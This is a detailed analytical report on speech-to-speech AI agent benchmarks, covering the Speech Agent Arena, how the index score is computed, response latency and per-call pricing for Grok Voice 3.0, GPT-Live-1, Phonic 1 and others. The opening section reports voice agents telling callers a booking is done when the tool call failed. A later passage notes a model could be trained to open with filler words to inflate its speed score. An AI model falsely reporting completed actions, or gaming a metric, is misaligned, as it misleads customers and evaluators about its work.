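Artificial Analysis noticed this gap between preference and task success when it launched the Arena. It reported that some calls can sound as though the agent has completed the action even though the necessary tool call failed. A participant who hears "You're all set for Wednesday at nine" has no reason to doubt it and votes before anyone has checked the booking, whereas a real patient would discover the failure on the day of the appointment.

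Artificial Analysis didn't report how many failed calls sounded successful to the caller. In other failed calls, the caller may have known that the agent was stuck. But a failure that sounds like a success doesn't count against a model in the vote.

The mix of scenarios also favours models that are pleasant to talk to but bad at using tools. In 20 of the 35 scenarios the agent has no action to take, so much of a model's rating can come from answering questions about yoga classes and pool towels. The separate rating for scenarios with tools is a better guide to support work, although callers still can't see the tool calls.

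Artificial Analysis listened to a selection of calls and found that the models participants preferred tended to reply quickly, sound natural and produce few odd noises. Participants may also prefer shorter calls. In the firm's demonstration recordings of the dental booking, which don't count towards the results, the call takes 2 minutes 12 seconds with Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Minimal and 3 minutes 10 seconds with Grok Voice 2.0. A single recording of each is weak evidence, but a caller could reasonably like an agent less for taking almost a minute longer over a simple booking.

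A model can do well on both preference and task success, and Gemini 3.8 Live and Grok Voice 3.0 are near the top on both. In August, ElevenLabs' standard cascaded agent also did well, ranking third of 21 entries for task success, with 90.5%, and fifth for preference, with a score of 937. The cascaded agents from Deepgram and Inworld completed only 73.7% and 69.9% of tasks, so the supplier mattered more than the design.

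A business should look at task success first if mistakes are expensive, because customers can't report errors they haven't noticed. Preference matters more once several models are reliable enough, because a caller who finds the agent tiresome may ask for a person before the agent's skill with tools can help.

### Who votes, and about what

A preference rating depends on who votes and what conversations they have. *Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of blind comparison, run at Scale, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers. The voters were people using Scale's chat platform for their own purposes, in more than 60 languages. On fewer than 5% of spoken prompts, the platform played answers from two models and asked which was better.

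GPT-Realtime-1.5, which was third of 21 in the Arena's August ranking, came last of six models in this study. It also lost to its predecessor, which it beat in the Arena. The researchers attribute its poor result largely to trouble understanding short, noisy recordings and languages other than English. It replied in English to about 20% of prompts in other languages. The Arena's ranking could therefore mislead a company with customers in several countries.

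A version of Grok Voice from before April 2026 came third in the same comparison, with a rating of 1024. Its answers were short, and listeners tended to prefer longer ones. When Gosai and colleagues adjusted for style, mainly length, its rating rose to 1093, just behind the leader's 1102. In the Arena, the dental agent is told to keep its replies short, which should suit a model like this better.

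Scale's researchers also did more to keep irrelevant factors from affecting the vote. They compared only voices of the same gender, because a voice's gender can affect preferences. They also corrected for a slight advantage for whichever answer played first, and held back the faster answer until both were ready. Artificial Analysis' published method doesn't mention matching voices or correcting for order. It leaves each model's natural delay in place, which makes sense for phone calls because a real caller would have to wait too.

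Scale's voters had real reasons to talk, but about three-quarters of their prompts were chat or general questions, so there was seldom an action to check. The Arena's scripted tasks make checking possible, but the callers have no problem of their own. The participant playing Joanne Mitchell doesn't have toothache, reads the member number off a card, knows that the call is a test, and by the second call has already been through the same conversation once. A real Starlink customer with no internet may be angry, may not know where the serial number is, and won't feel obliged to stay on the line.

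### Private scenarios and automated judges

Keeping 34 of the 35 scenarios private makes it hard for a company to tune its model to the test. This is a strength in a ranking that companies quote in their advertising.

Privacy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Because Sierra's tasks are public, reviewers could discover that the simulated customer caused some failures. Nobody outside Artificial Analysis can do the same for the Arena, because it doesn't publish the participants' recordings or transcripts either. Only 15 scenarios use tools, so one faulty scenario could change the scores a lot. If participants received all 15 equally often, a scenario that every model failed would take 6.7 points off every score, more than Grok Voice 3.0's failure rate. Grok's high score makes a fault that severe very unlikely, but a scenario that favored one model could still change the ranking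 of the top models.

The Wilson interval doesn't cover this risk. It shows how much a rate might vary with a different set of calls on the same scenarios. A new set of 15 tasks could easily change the rate by more than that.

The automated judges are another source of error. The second judge's task is much easier than that of the judge in Im's experiment, which was given only transcripts, because it is also given the tool calls the agent made and the ones the task required. It shouldn't pass an agent that only claims to have made a booking. But it still has to compare the details with a transcript, so if the transcript contains the wrong time, it can mark a correct booking as a failure.

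The first judge's exclusions could inflate weak agents' scores. Its instructions keep a call in the results if the agent had a reasonable chance to act and failed. But if an agent is so slow or confusing that the participant gives up before asking for the appointment, the judge may blame the participant and remove the call. Artificial Analysis has published the full instructions for both judges, but its description of the method doesn't include how many of each model's calls the first judge removes or how often the judges agree with people. Those figures would be useful for models above 90%, where a few calls decide the order.

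## How the index score is computed and where the lead came from

The index is a plain average of four results. Grok Voice 3.0's 3.7-point lead over GPT-Live-1 in October came from logic puzzles and simple bookings. Most of its 4.3-point lead over Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking came from the blind calls with people. Phonic 1 then overtook Grok because of one component, τ-Voice's simulated service calls.

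### The formula

Big Bench Audio, τ-Voice and the Task Success Rate are already percentages. Preference Elo isn't, so Artificial Analysis converts it to an Arena Score before taking the average:

Arena Score = 100 / (1 + 10^((800 − Elo) / 400))

Index = (Big Bench Audio + τ-Voice + Arena Score + Task Success Rate) / 4

The Arena Score is the predicted percentage of people who would prefer the model to an opponent rated 800, based on the model's own rating. A model rated 800 therefore gets 50, and one rated 1000 gets 76.

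SpaceXSI listed Grok Voice 3.0's rating as 1070 at launch, which gives the published score as follows:

- The exponent is (800 − 1070)/400 = −0.675, and 10^−0.675 is 0.211.
- The Arena Score is 100/1.211 = 82.6.
- The index score is (98.5 + 71.6 + 82.6 + 94.8)/4 = 86.9.

GPT-Live-1 with GPT-6 Astra had a launch-day rating of 1048, which gives an Arena Score of 80.7 and leads to its published index score of 83.2. Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking had a launch-day rating of 990, which gives an Arena Score of 74.9 and leads to its published index score of 82.6.

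When a model first qualifies for publication, Artificial Analysis freezes the Elo rating used in the model's index score, so later votes don't change the score. A later copy of the leaderboard shows that Grok Voice 3.0's rating had fallen to 1053 by late November, but its index score was still 86.9. With the newer rating, it would have been 86.5.

The published scores of older models don't quite fit this rule. Grok Voice 2.0 had a rating of 908 on the Arena's first list in August, which would give it an index score of 78.3. Its actual score of 81.3 corresponds to a rating of about 1009, close to the 1011 that SpaceXSI listed in October. Artificial Analysis probably took new ratings for the older models after the first list. This made the comparison fairer, because ratings across the Arena had since risen, but it means a "frozen" rating can still change.

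### The lead over OpenAI and Google

Each component counts for a quarter of the index score, so a quarter of the gap between two models on a component carries over to the index. On Big Bench Audio, for example, Grok Voice 3.0 beat GPT-Live-1 by 8.4 points, which added 2.1 points to its lead on the index.

| Component | Lead over GPT-Live-1 (with GPT-6 Astra) | Lead over Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking |
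|---|---|---|
| Big Bench Audio | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| τ-Voice | −0.7 | +0.8 |
| Arena Score | +0.5 | +1.9 |
| Task Success Rate | +1.9 | +1.4 |
| Index | +3.7 | +4.3 |

(The first column adds up to 3.8 because of rounding.)

More than half of Grok Voice 3.0's lead over GPT-Live-1 comes from the spoken puzzles, the component least like a support call. A buyer who doesn't care about puzzles could average the other three results. Grok Voice 3.0 would then score 83.0 and GPT-Live-1 80.9, a lead of 2.1 points.

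Most of the remaining lead comes from task success in the Arena, which gives a business that mainly takes appointments or orders a good reason to prefer Grok Voice 3.0. The index lead is little help to a business with long, complicated calls like those in τ-Voice, because GPT-Live-1 scored slightly higher on that component. But τ-Voice would have to count for about two-thirds of the index for GPT-Live-1 to lead overall.

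The comparison also depends on which reasoning model GPT-Live-1 uses. With Sol, it scored 80.1, 6.8 points behind Grok Voice 3.0, and τ-Voice accounts for 3.1 of those points. Grok Voice will therefore probably handle complicated calls better than GPT-Live-1 with Sol, although GPT-Live-1 with GPT-6 Astra did better than Grok Voice on them.

The lead over Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking is more relevant to support work because about three-quarters of it comes from the blind calls and almost none from the puzzles.

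The total can be misleading. Google's standard Gemini 3.8 Live scored 74.5, 12.4 points less than Grok Voice 3.0, and τ-Voice accounts for 10.4 of those points. The gap would hardly matter to a business that mostly takes bookings, because the two models did about equally well in the Arena.

### How big a lead has to be

Artificial Analysis calculates margins of error for the Arena's ratings and task success rates, but its method for the index doesn't include one for the overall score. A rough margin can be worked out from the components. If their errors are independent, the margin on the gap between two models' index scores is

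√(m₁² + m₂² + m₃² + m₄²) / 4

where each *m* is the margin on the gap for one component. The estimates below assume that each model's Elo has a margin of 28 points and that each had 250 eligible calls for task success, both typical of the Arena's first results. For τ-Voice, they cautiously treat repeated trials as adding no information.

| Component | Margin on the gap with GPT-Live-1 (with GPT-6 Astra) | Margin on the gap with Phonic 1 |
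|---|---|---|
| Big Bench Audio | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| τ-Voice | 7.4 | 7.1 |
| Arena Score | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Task Success Rate | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Index | 2.4 | 2.3 |

The index margin is smaller than most of the component margins because errors in different components partly cancel out.

Grok Voice 3.0 leads GPT-Live-1 by 3.7 points and Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking by 4.3. The margin of error for each lead is about 2.4 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation for either. Without the puzzles, however, the lead over GPT-Live-1 falls to 2.1 points, which is within the margin of about 3.2 for an average of three components. The evidence that Grok Voice 3.0 is the better model overall therefore depends on the puzzles.

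These margins may be too small. Models that were new in October may have had fewer Arena calls than the estimates assume, and the margins, like those for the separate components, account only for random variation.

Index scores can also change after publication. *Google Gemini 3.8 Live Scores 82.6% in Speech AI* (Blake, 2026) reported in September that Google's model led with 82.6, ahead of GPT-Live-1 with GPT-6 Astra at 81.5. By the time SpaceXSI published its comparison on 14 October, GPT-Live-1 had 83.2 and was ahead of Google. The cause of this 1.7-point rise is unclear, though it may have been a correction. It would take a 6.8-point increase on a single component, or smaller changes on several, to produce it.

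### What version 3.0 improved

Grok Voice 2.0 was about two points behind GPT-Live-1 on the index. Most of the improvement that put version 3.0 ahead came from τ-Voice, where its score rose by 15.1 points, adding 3.8 points to the index. Preference added 1.4 points, Big Bench Audio 0.3, and task success less than 0.1.

Grok Voice 3.0 needed its gain on τ-Voice to pass GPT-Live-1, even though τ-Voice is the one component on which it still trails. Version 2.0 was already well ahead of OpenAI's model on puzzles and task success but 18 points behind on τ-Voice, and version 3.0 closed most of that gap. If version 3.0 had kept version 2.0's τ-Voice score and made only its other improvements, it would have scored 83.1 on the index, just below GPT-Live-1's 83.2.

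This is the most useful result in the comparison for existing customers. An agent that handles complicated account problems should gain more from the upgrade than one that books appointments, because version 2.0 was already almost as good as version 3.0 at the Arena's tasks.

### Four versions of the index

The formula has changed three times since the index began:

| Index version | In use | Components, equally weighted |
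|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | June to August 2026 | Big Bench Audio, Full Duplex Bench, τ-Voice |
| 1.1 | August 2026 | The same three plus the Arena Score |
| 2.0 | August to December 2026 | Big Bench Audio, τ-Voice, Arena Score, Task Success Rate |
| 2.1 | Since December 2026 | The same four, with τ-Voice 2.0 in place of τ-Voice 1.0 |

Version 1.1 probably lasted only days, because the Arena opened on 24 August and version 2.0 dates from the same month. The main change in version 2.0 was to replace Full Duplex Bench, the test of conversational timing, with the Task Success Rate. A likely reason is that many models already scored near the maximum on timing. Since then, timing has affected the index only indirectly, for example when a participant votes against a model that kept interrupting.

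Scores from different months can differ because the formula changed. Grok Voice 2.0 scored 82.9 under index version 1.0 and 81.3 under version 2.0, although its results on the older tests had not changed. Nearly all of the drop came from adding the Arena Score, because the model's 77.1 was lower than its average on the other tests. The new version also replaced the model's 95.1% for timing with its 94.6% for task success, which made almost no difference.

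Other models' scores changed much more. In the summer, Alibaba's Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus led Grok Voice 2.0 with a score of 84.1, according to Basenor's *Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 Hits #1*, a post on a retailer's blog. Under index version 2.0, the Alibaba model scored 69.5. On fixed recordings, it scored 99.2% on the puzzles and 98.4% for timing. But in live calls, people usually preferred other models, and it failed 22% of its tasks. Its drop of almost 15 points suggests that the early index overrated models that were good at responding to recordings.

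The change also swapped the top two models in the first ranking. In June, Artificial Analysis put OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 first with 77.2 and Grok Voice 1.0 second with 75.7. OpenAI's model was far better at conversational timing, 95.3% to 77.8%. Once timing no longer counted, Grok Voice 1.0 led 73.7 to 73.6, even though it also scored lower than OpenAI's model on the task that replaced timing.

Grok Voice 3.0's October lead doesn't depend on the formula in this way. The scores can be recalculated under the older versions, using the launch-day ratings and the results on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard:

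| Model | Index 1.0 | Index 1.1 | Index 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 89.0 | 87.4 | 86.9 |
| GPT-Live-1 (with GPT-6 Astra) | 86.5 | 85.0 | 83.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking | 86.1 | 83.3 | 82.6 |
| Grok Voice 2.0 | 82.9 | 81.5 | 81.3 |

Grok Voice 3.0 leads OpenAI and Google under all three formulas, but version 2.0 favours it most. Its lead over GPT-Live-1 is 2.5 points under version 1.0, 2.4 under version 1.1 and 3.7 under version 2.0. The lead is largest under version 2.0 because Grok beats GPT-Live-1 by 2.1 points on timing but by 7.4 on task success. Artificial Analysis switched to version 2.0 at least six weeks before SpaceXSI released Grok Voice 3.0, so the change wasn't a response to the new model's results.

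### How Phonic 1 took first place

Phonic 1 scored 87.1 on 29 October, 15 days after Grok Voice 3.0 took the lead. The gap of 0.2 points hides large differences in both directions. With the Elo of 1012 that Phonic 1 had in mid-November, its Arena Score is 77.2, and the comparison works out as follows:

| Component | Grok Voice 3.0 | Phonic 1 (High) | Effect on Grok's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Bench Audio | 98.5 | 98.9 | −0.1 |
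| τ-Voice | 71.6 | 79.9 | −2.1 |
| Arena Score | 82.6 | 77.2 | +1.3 |
| Task Success Rate | 94.8 | 92.3 | +0.6 |
| Index | 86.9 | 87.1 | −0.2 |

Phonic 1 scored higher than Grok Voice 3.0 because its advantage on τ-Voice slightly outweighed Grok's advantages in the blind calls. About 58% of people who called both are predicted to prefer Grok. A company has some reason to prefer Phonic 1 if its support calls are complicated, or Grok if it cares more about how pleasant the calls are.

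The overall order means very little because the gap between the two models is about a tenth of the estimated margin of error. A ten-point change in either model's Elo score would be enough to close or double the gap.

The order also depends on an arbitrary number in the Arena Score formula. The index compares every model with an opponent rated 800, and the best models beat that opponent so often that the differences between their scores shrink. If Artificial Analysis had used an opponent rated 1000, the level at which it fixes the scale, Grok's preference advantage would have counted for more, and Grok Voice 3.0 would have scored 81.2 to Phonic 1's 80.7. Buyers have no particular reason to prefer an opponent rated 800, and one rated 900 would also have kept Grok in first place.

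The components have equal weights, but τ-Voice affects the ranking more than task success does because its scores vary more. Among the 22 entries with index scores in mid-November, τ-Voice results ranged from 15.1% to 79.9%, while task success ranged from 60.3% to 94.8%. This is defensible because τ-Voice is the hardest of the four tests and leaves models the most room to improve, but it makes the ranking sensitive to any flaws in τ-Voice.

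Phonic 1 has no Full Duplex Bench score, so it could plausibly have scored higher or lower than Grok Voice 3.0 under the older index formulas. To match Grok Voice 3.0 under version 1.0, Phonic 1 would need a timing score of at least 88.3%, which 24 of the 37 tested models reached. Under version 1.1, it would need about 93.6%, which 17 reached.

Phonic's next version, Phonic 1.1, has a clearer lead. By late November it led the index with 89.1, 2.2 points ahead of Grok Voice 3.0. Artificial Analysis reports that it scored 82.8% on τ-Voice, and its advantage on that test accounts for more than the whole lead. It had also caught up with Grok on preference, where both models were rated 1053. Grok kept a small advantage in task success, 94.8% to 92.9%. Phonic's overall lead is about as large as the estimated margin of error, so Phonic 1.1 is probably the better model on these tests.

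### Models without an index score

In mid-November, 25 of the 47 entries on the leaderboard had no index score because they lacked a result on at least one component. Grok Voice 3.0's rank was therefore among the 22 entries with a score, not all the speech-to-speech models that Artificial Analysis had tested.

Some of the missing models couldn't have challenged Grok Voice 3.0. Amazon's Nova 2.0 Sonic lacked only a τ-Voice result, but it completed 57.1% of its Arena tasks, so even a perfect τ-Voice score would have given it only about 79 on the index. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni Plus Realtime was in a similar position.

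StepAudio 3 Realtime is harder to rule out. It had the best mid-November scores for puzzles and timing, but no results for τ-Voice or the Arena. To match Grok Voice 3.0, it would have to average 82.6 on the other three components, a level that only Grok Voice 3.0, Phonic 1 and Phonic 1.1 have reached. That seems unlikely because the model takes nearly nine seconds to start answering, and callers would probably hate the wait. Ant Group's Ming-3.0-audio-flash, which led the puzzles in late November, had no results on the other components, so its place is unknown.

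The index also excludes most cascaded systems, but it includes the two versions of Eleven Realtime (with scores of 77.3 and 64.4), presumably because ElevenLabs sells its cascade as a single speech-to-speech model. A buyer considering a cascaded system from another supplier would have to compare it with Grok Voice 3.0 using only the Arena results.

### The December revision

The index changed again at the start of December. Version 2.1 uses τ-Voice 2.0, according to Artificial Analysis' *音声対話ベンチマークの方法論*, the Japanese version of its methodology page. For this version, the firm also recalculated the Arena ratings from all votes and updated the task success rates. Only the Big Bench Audio results stayed the same.

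This could easily change the order of the leading models. Phonic 1's lead over Grok Voice 3.0 would disappear if its advantage on τ-Voice shrank from 8.3 points to 7.4 and nothing else changed. τ-Voice 2.0 has new tasks and a new simulated caller. The new ratings could also raise or lower either model's score. The October and November scores of all three models come from index version 2.0, so they aren't comparable with version 2.1 scores.

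## How fast the model answers

On spoken logic puzzles, Grok Voice 3.0 starts its reply after an average of 0.81 seconds. OpenAI's and Google's highest-scoring models take about 1.35 seconds. Phonic 1 and SpaceXSI's own previous model are both faster than Grok Voice 3.0. The puzzles involve no phone line or tools, so these times don't measure how long a Starlink customer would wait for a credit.

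### What a caller waits for

A caller hears a single silence, but several delays can contribute to it:

| Delay | What happens during it | Who can shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| End of speech | The system decides that the caller has finished and not just paused | The model's developer |
| Model | The model works out how to begin and produces its first sound | The model's developer |
| Tools | Another system looks up the account or issues the credit | Mostly the business |
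| Network | Audio travels between the business's software and the model's servers | Either, by using servers that are closer together |
| Phone line | The phone network carries the caller's last word in and the agent's first word back | The phone company |

Network delay depends partly on distance. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a server 5,000 kilometres away adds at least 0.05 seconds to each exchange. Using tools can take far longer. On EVA-Bench, the most accurate cascaded system took more than five seconds to answer when it used a tool.

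In older designs, the model's delay came after the end-of-speech delay. Uberti and Malkani of OpenAI explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (2026) that a very small model called a turn detector first decided whether the caller had finished, and the much larger language model could start only after that. GPT-Live no longer has a turn detector in the audio path.

Linguists who time ordinary conversations typically find a gap of about 0.2 seconds between speakers. That is too short to plan a sentence, so listeners must start preparing their answers while the other person is still talking. But people are often slower. In Shamsaie and Modarressi's benchmark, they took more than a second to respond to about a fifth of the remarks that called for an immediate answer. A pause of 0.81 seconds is slow for a conversation between people, but not unusual.

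### How Artificial Analysis measures it

Time to first audio is the number of seconds a model takes to produce its first sound in reply. Artificial Analysis reports the average over the Big Bench Audio puzzles. This average includes the model's own delay but not delays from tools or the phone line. Artificial Analysis doesn't specify how much of the end-of-speech delay is included, or how far its computers are from each company's servers.

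These were the times in mid-November on Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*:

| Model | Time to first audio | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Deepslate Opal | 0.44 seconds | None |
| Eleven Realtime v1 Max | 0.57 seconds | 77.3 |
| Phonic 1 (High) | 0.61 seconds | 87.1 |
| Grok Voice 2.0 | 0.70 seconds | 81.3 |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 0.81 seconds | 86.9 |
| Grok Voice 1.0 | 1.25 seconds | 73.7 |
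| GPT-Live-1 (with GPT-6 Astra) | 1.34 seconds | 83.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking | 1.35 seconds | 82.6 |

Speed alone is of little use. Raon SpeechChat, the fastest model on the leaderboard, starts replying in 0.04 seconds, sooner than people usually do, but it answers only 57.5% of the puzzles correctly. Deepslate Opal completed 17.5% of τ-Voice's simulated service calls.

A low average can also include occasional long waits. Suppose a model started answering after 0.6 seconds on 950 of the 1,000 puzzles and after 4.8 seconds on the other 50. Its average would be 0.81 seconds, the same as Grok Voice 3.0's, but the longer waits could make callers wonder whether the call had dropped. Artificial Analysis doesn't publish the spread of times behind its averages, so readers can't tell how much longer than 0.81 seconds Grok Voice 3.0's slowest replies take.

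LiveKit's *Benchmarks* times voice agents' language models under conditions closer to a real call. Every ten minutes, LiveKit replays the same scripted support conversation to each model, with a long set of instructions and five tools. It times the model's replies to five of the customer's turns, two of which require the model to choose the right tool. It reports the median and the times that the slowest 5% and 1% of replies exceed, and it measures network delay separately. A buyer could run the same kind of test on Grok Voice using recordings of its own customers.

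### Under one second, and "class-leading"

At launch, SpaceXSI advertised "class-leading latency at under one second". The model does answer in under a second on Artificial Analysis' measure, but that isn't unusual. Of the 40 entries with a time in mid-November, 17 were under a second, including an OpenAI model from August 2025.

Nine of the 40 entries were faster than Grok Voice 3.0, but most of them either had no index score or came out after it. On release day, it was therefore fair to call the model class-leading if the class meant competing models that also did well on the index. That soon stopped being true. ElevenLabs released Eleven Realtime six days later, and Phonic 1 then beat Grok Voice 3.0 on both speed and index score.

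The claim also leaves out Grok Voice 2.0, which starts 0.11 seconds sooner than version 3.0. Few callers would notice the difference, but it means the October release made the model more accurate but not quicker to start. Version 3.0 may reason a little longer before it speaks, though SpaceXSI hasn't explained the change.

The large improvement in speed came in July, when version 2.0 cut the time it took to start talking from 1.25 seconds to 0.70. Version 1.0 was more capable than the older Grok Voice Fast 1.0 but took 0.47 seconds longer to start. xAI said in April that version 1.0's background reasoning added no delay. The reasoning may not be the cause, because a larger model would also be slower.

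Speed comparisons depend heavily on the choice of competitor. In December 2025, for example, xAI said that its first voice model for developers started answering in under a second on average, nearly five times faster than the "closest competitor". That competitor was probably Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio Dialog Thinking. It took 3.87 seconds to start, almost exactly five times the 0.78 seconds of Grok Voice Fast 1.0, and it scored 90.7% on the puzzles, close to Grok's 93.3%. If so, xAI meant closest in accuracy. The version of the same Google model without thinking started faster than Grok, in 0.63 seconds, but answered far fewer puzzles correctly.

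### The 40% advantage over GPT-Live-1

SpaceXSI also claims that Grok Voice 3.0 is 40% faster than GPT-Live-1, but reports differ on what the company measured. Riley writes that Grok Voice 3.0 produced its first audio about 40% faster on τ-Voice. 杨 mentions 40% lower latency alongside the τ-Voice scores but doesn't say the latency was measured on that test.

The speed claim almost certainly comes from Big Bench Audio. Grok's time to first audio on that test is 0.81 seconds, 39.6% less than GPT-Live-1's 1.34 seconds, which rounds to the advertised figure. Artificial Analysis' method has no other speed measure, and the firm takes this one from the Big Bench Audio puzzles. xAI had already plotted puzzle scores against latency in a December chart. SpaceXSI could have timed the τ-Voice calls itself and got the same percentage, but that would be an unlikely coincidence.

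Grok's 40% advantage was measured on puzzles, so it shows only that Grok begins to speak about half a second sooner when the audio is clean and there is nothing to look up. The gap could be wider or narrower on a real call. Results from noisy calls with tools would give a buyer direct evidence about support work.

OpenAI had published no latency measurements for GPT-Live when it launched in ChatGPT, according to *one model talks another one thinks*.

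### A quick start and a slow answer

Time to first audio measures the delay before the model's first sound, whatever that sound is. A model that says "Okay, so" after half a second gets a better time than one that gives the full answer after one second. A company could therefore improve its figure by training its model to open with a filler word.

Time to first audio is a less reliable guide to when an answer will arrive in newer designs, because they separate talking from reasoning. GPT-Live-1's voice model can start a sentence while a second model is still working. Switching the second model from GPT-6 Astra to Sol changed the time to first audio by only 0.1 seconds. Grok Voice reasons while it speaks, so its first audio doesn't show when it will have an answer either.

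LiveKit considers the time to the first complete sentence more important than the time to the first piece of text. In a cascaded system, the agent can start talking once that sentence is ready, and a model that opens with a short fragment may take much longer to finish the sentence. This measure wouldn't count a fragment such as "Okay, so", but it would count "Let me look into that for you", even though that sentence gives the customer no information.

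A business also needs to know how long the agent takes to finish the job. Suppose that a customer asks two agents for a credit after an outage. The times below are invented:

| Time after the customer stops speaking | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| First sound | 0.6 seconds | 1.3 seconds |
| First complete sentence | 0.9 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| First sentence that answers the question | 7 seconds | 4 seconds |
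| Credit issued | 9 seconds | 5 seconds |

Agent A does better on both of the usual measures, but Agent B finishes the call sooner. Agent A's quick start still has some value, because a caller who hears "Let me look into that" knows that the agent understood them and the line is working.

In the demonstration recordings of the dental booking, Grok Voice 2.0's call was longer than Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Minimal's, although Grok starts speaking sooner on the puzzles (0.70 seconds versus 0.96). A few extra questions or wordy replies can easily take more time than a fast start saves.

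### Phonic's five-tool demonstration

Phonic has published a comparison that comes closer to timing the whole task. In a demonstration with five tool calls, it reported 1.1 seconds for its own model and 15.7 seconds for GPT-Live, which makes its model about 14 times as fast. On the puzzles, Phonic's model starts answering only about twice as fast as GPT-Live-1 with GPT-6 Astra.

Phonic 1's early tool calls could explain much of the difference. If GPT-Live started its five calls only after the caller had finished, ran them one after another, and took about three seconds for each, the calls would account for the whole 15.7 seconds.

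The result is believable as an example but can't be treated as typical. Phonic chose the task, and a request that needs five lookups favors Phonic's main feature more than almost any other would. The advantage would shrink if the caller gave the account number last, because most lookups can't begin without it, or if the business allowed early lookups but not early credits. The caller would also find 15.7 seconds of silence much worse than 15.7 seconds of useful questions from GPT-Live's voice model.

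No comparable independent figure exists for Grok Voice 3.0, and xAI's claim about version 2.0's early tool calls came without times for finished tasks.

### Do callers prefer faster models?

When it opened the Speech Agent Arena in August, Artificial Analysis observed that Preference Elo generally rose as time to first audio fell. It gave three examples:

| Model | Time to first audio | Preference Elo, August |
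|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Minimal | 0.96 seconds | 1046 |
| GPT-Realtime-2 (High) | 1.14 seconds | 914 |
| Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus | 1.54 seconds | 699 |

The firm took this as a sign that responsiveness contributes to a better conversation. It probably does, but the comparison can't show how much, because the models come from different companies and differ in many ways besides speed. For example, the models people preferred also tended to sound more natural. If a company with good engineers makes its model both quick and pleasant to listen to, speed and preference will rise together even if callers care only about the voice.

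The link between faster replies and higher ratings was also weak by November. For the 25 entries that then had both figures, the correlation between delay and preference was −0.10, where −1 would be a perfect link and 0 would be none. Without Gemini 3.1 Flash Live High, which takes 2.99 seconds to start but still had a rating of 1062, the correlation is −0.40, a moderate link.

Comparing versions of the same product removes some of the other differences, such as the voice:

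| Product | Faster version | Slower version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | Minimal: 0.96 seconds, rated 1089 | High: 2.99 seconds, rated 1062 |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | Minimal: 0.97 seconds, rated 933 | High: 1.21 seconds, rated 931 |
| GPT-Live-1 | With Sol: 1.24 seconds, rated 1037 | With GPT-6 Astra: 1.34 seconds, rated 1027 |

The faster version has the higher rating each time, but even the largest gap, 27 points, is within the usual margin of error. For Gemini, two extra seconds of delay apparently lowered the rating very little. This doesn't mean that callers will accept three seconds of silence before every reply, because the delay was measured on puzzles. The model may need far less reasoning to give a swimming pool's opening hours, in which case the Arena's participants never experienced the full wait.

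A better test would add a random delay to one model's replies and have people compare the delayed and undelayed versions without knowing which was which. Any difference in the votes would then come from the delay. Other qualities also matter a lot, since people rated Grok Voice 3.0 well above version 2.0 even though the newer version takes slightly longer to start replying.

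## What a call costs

Grok Voice 3.0 costs $0.08 a minute, or $4.80 an hour, so a business pays $0.48 for a six-minute support call before phone charges. On Artificial Analysis' cost measure, it is cheaper than OpenAI's strongest voice models but more expensive than Google's.

Versions 2.0 and 3.0 have the same per-minute price, so the October upgrade didn't raise it. The summer upgrade raised it by 60%, from $0.05 for version 1.0 to $0.08 for version 2.0. xAI's July announcement gave the new price without mentioning the old one. The automatic switch to version 2.0 on 5 August raised the price for agents that used the grok-voice-latest alias. In June, the company's product page, SpaceXSI's *Grok Voice*, had promised pricing with "no hidden fees, minimums, or force upgrades". By October, the company's price list, SpaceXSI's *Key Information*, included only versions 2.0 and 3.0, both at $0.08.

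### What counts as a minute, and what costs extra

By default, SpaceXSI charges for the whole time a session is open, including silence. If a Starlink customer spends two minutes outside checking a cable, the business pays 16 cents for the wait. It also pays for the time its own account system takes to respond. With push-to-talk, an option for apps, SpaceXSI charges only for audio sent and received. A session can last up to two hours, so one left open by mistake could cost $9.60.

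The price list also includes these charges:

| Item | Charge |
|---|---|
| Text message from the business's software to the model | $0.004 |
| Web search | $0.005 |
| Search of the business's own documents | $0.0025 |
| Search of posts on X | $0.005 for each post found |

Most of these charges add little to the cost of a support call. Two document searches add half a cent, and there is no listed charge for custom functions, such as issuing a credit, or for sending their results back to the model. Searching X can be expensive, though, because a search that finds 20 posts costs 10 cents, which is more than the price of a minute of conversation.

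The October price list has no charge for a phone line. *Grok Voice Agent Builder pricing*, a guide from the software vendor eesel AI, reproduces a July price list that added $0.01 a minute for a phone number. With that charge added, the six-minute call would cost 54 cents. A business can also connect its own phone service, as SpaceXSI does with Twilio in a sample app, and pay that provider instead.

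### Paying by the minute or by the token

OpenAI charges for its GPT-Realtime models by the token. Each second of speech counts as 10 tokens for the caller and 20 for the agent. GPT-Realtime-2 costs $32 per million audio input tokens and $64 per million audio output tokens, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*. The caller's speech therefore costs about 2 cents a minute and the agent's about 8 cents.

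The model also processes the whole conversation again before each reply. OpenAI charges only $0.40 per million tokens for repeated input that it has cached, meaning kept ready for reuse, but it doesn't guarantee that caching will work every time. Suppose that a six-minute call has 20 exchanges, and that the caller and the agent each speak for nine seconds in every exchange:

- The caller's speech comes to 1,800 tokens and costs 5.8 cents.
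- The agent's speech comes to 3,600 tokens and costs 23.0 cents.
- Each exchange adds 270 tokens to the history, so the repeated input comes to 270 × (0 + 1 + … + 19) = 51,300 tokens. It costs 2.1 cents if all of it is cached and $1.64 if none is.

The call would cost 31 cents with perfect caching and $1.93 with none. Instructions, reasoning and tool results would add to either figure. If the call lasted twice as long, the repeated input would roughly quadruple, while the price of the call on Grok would only double.

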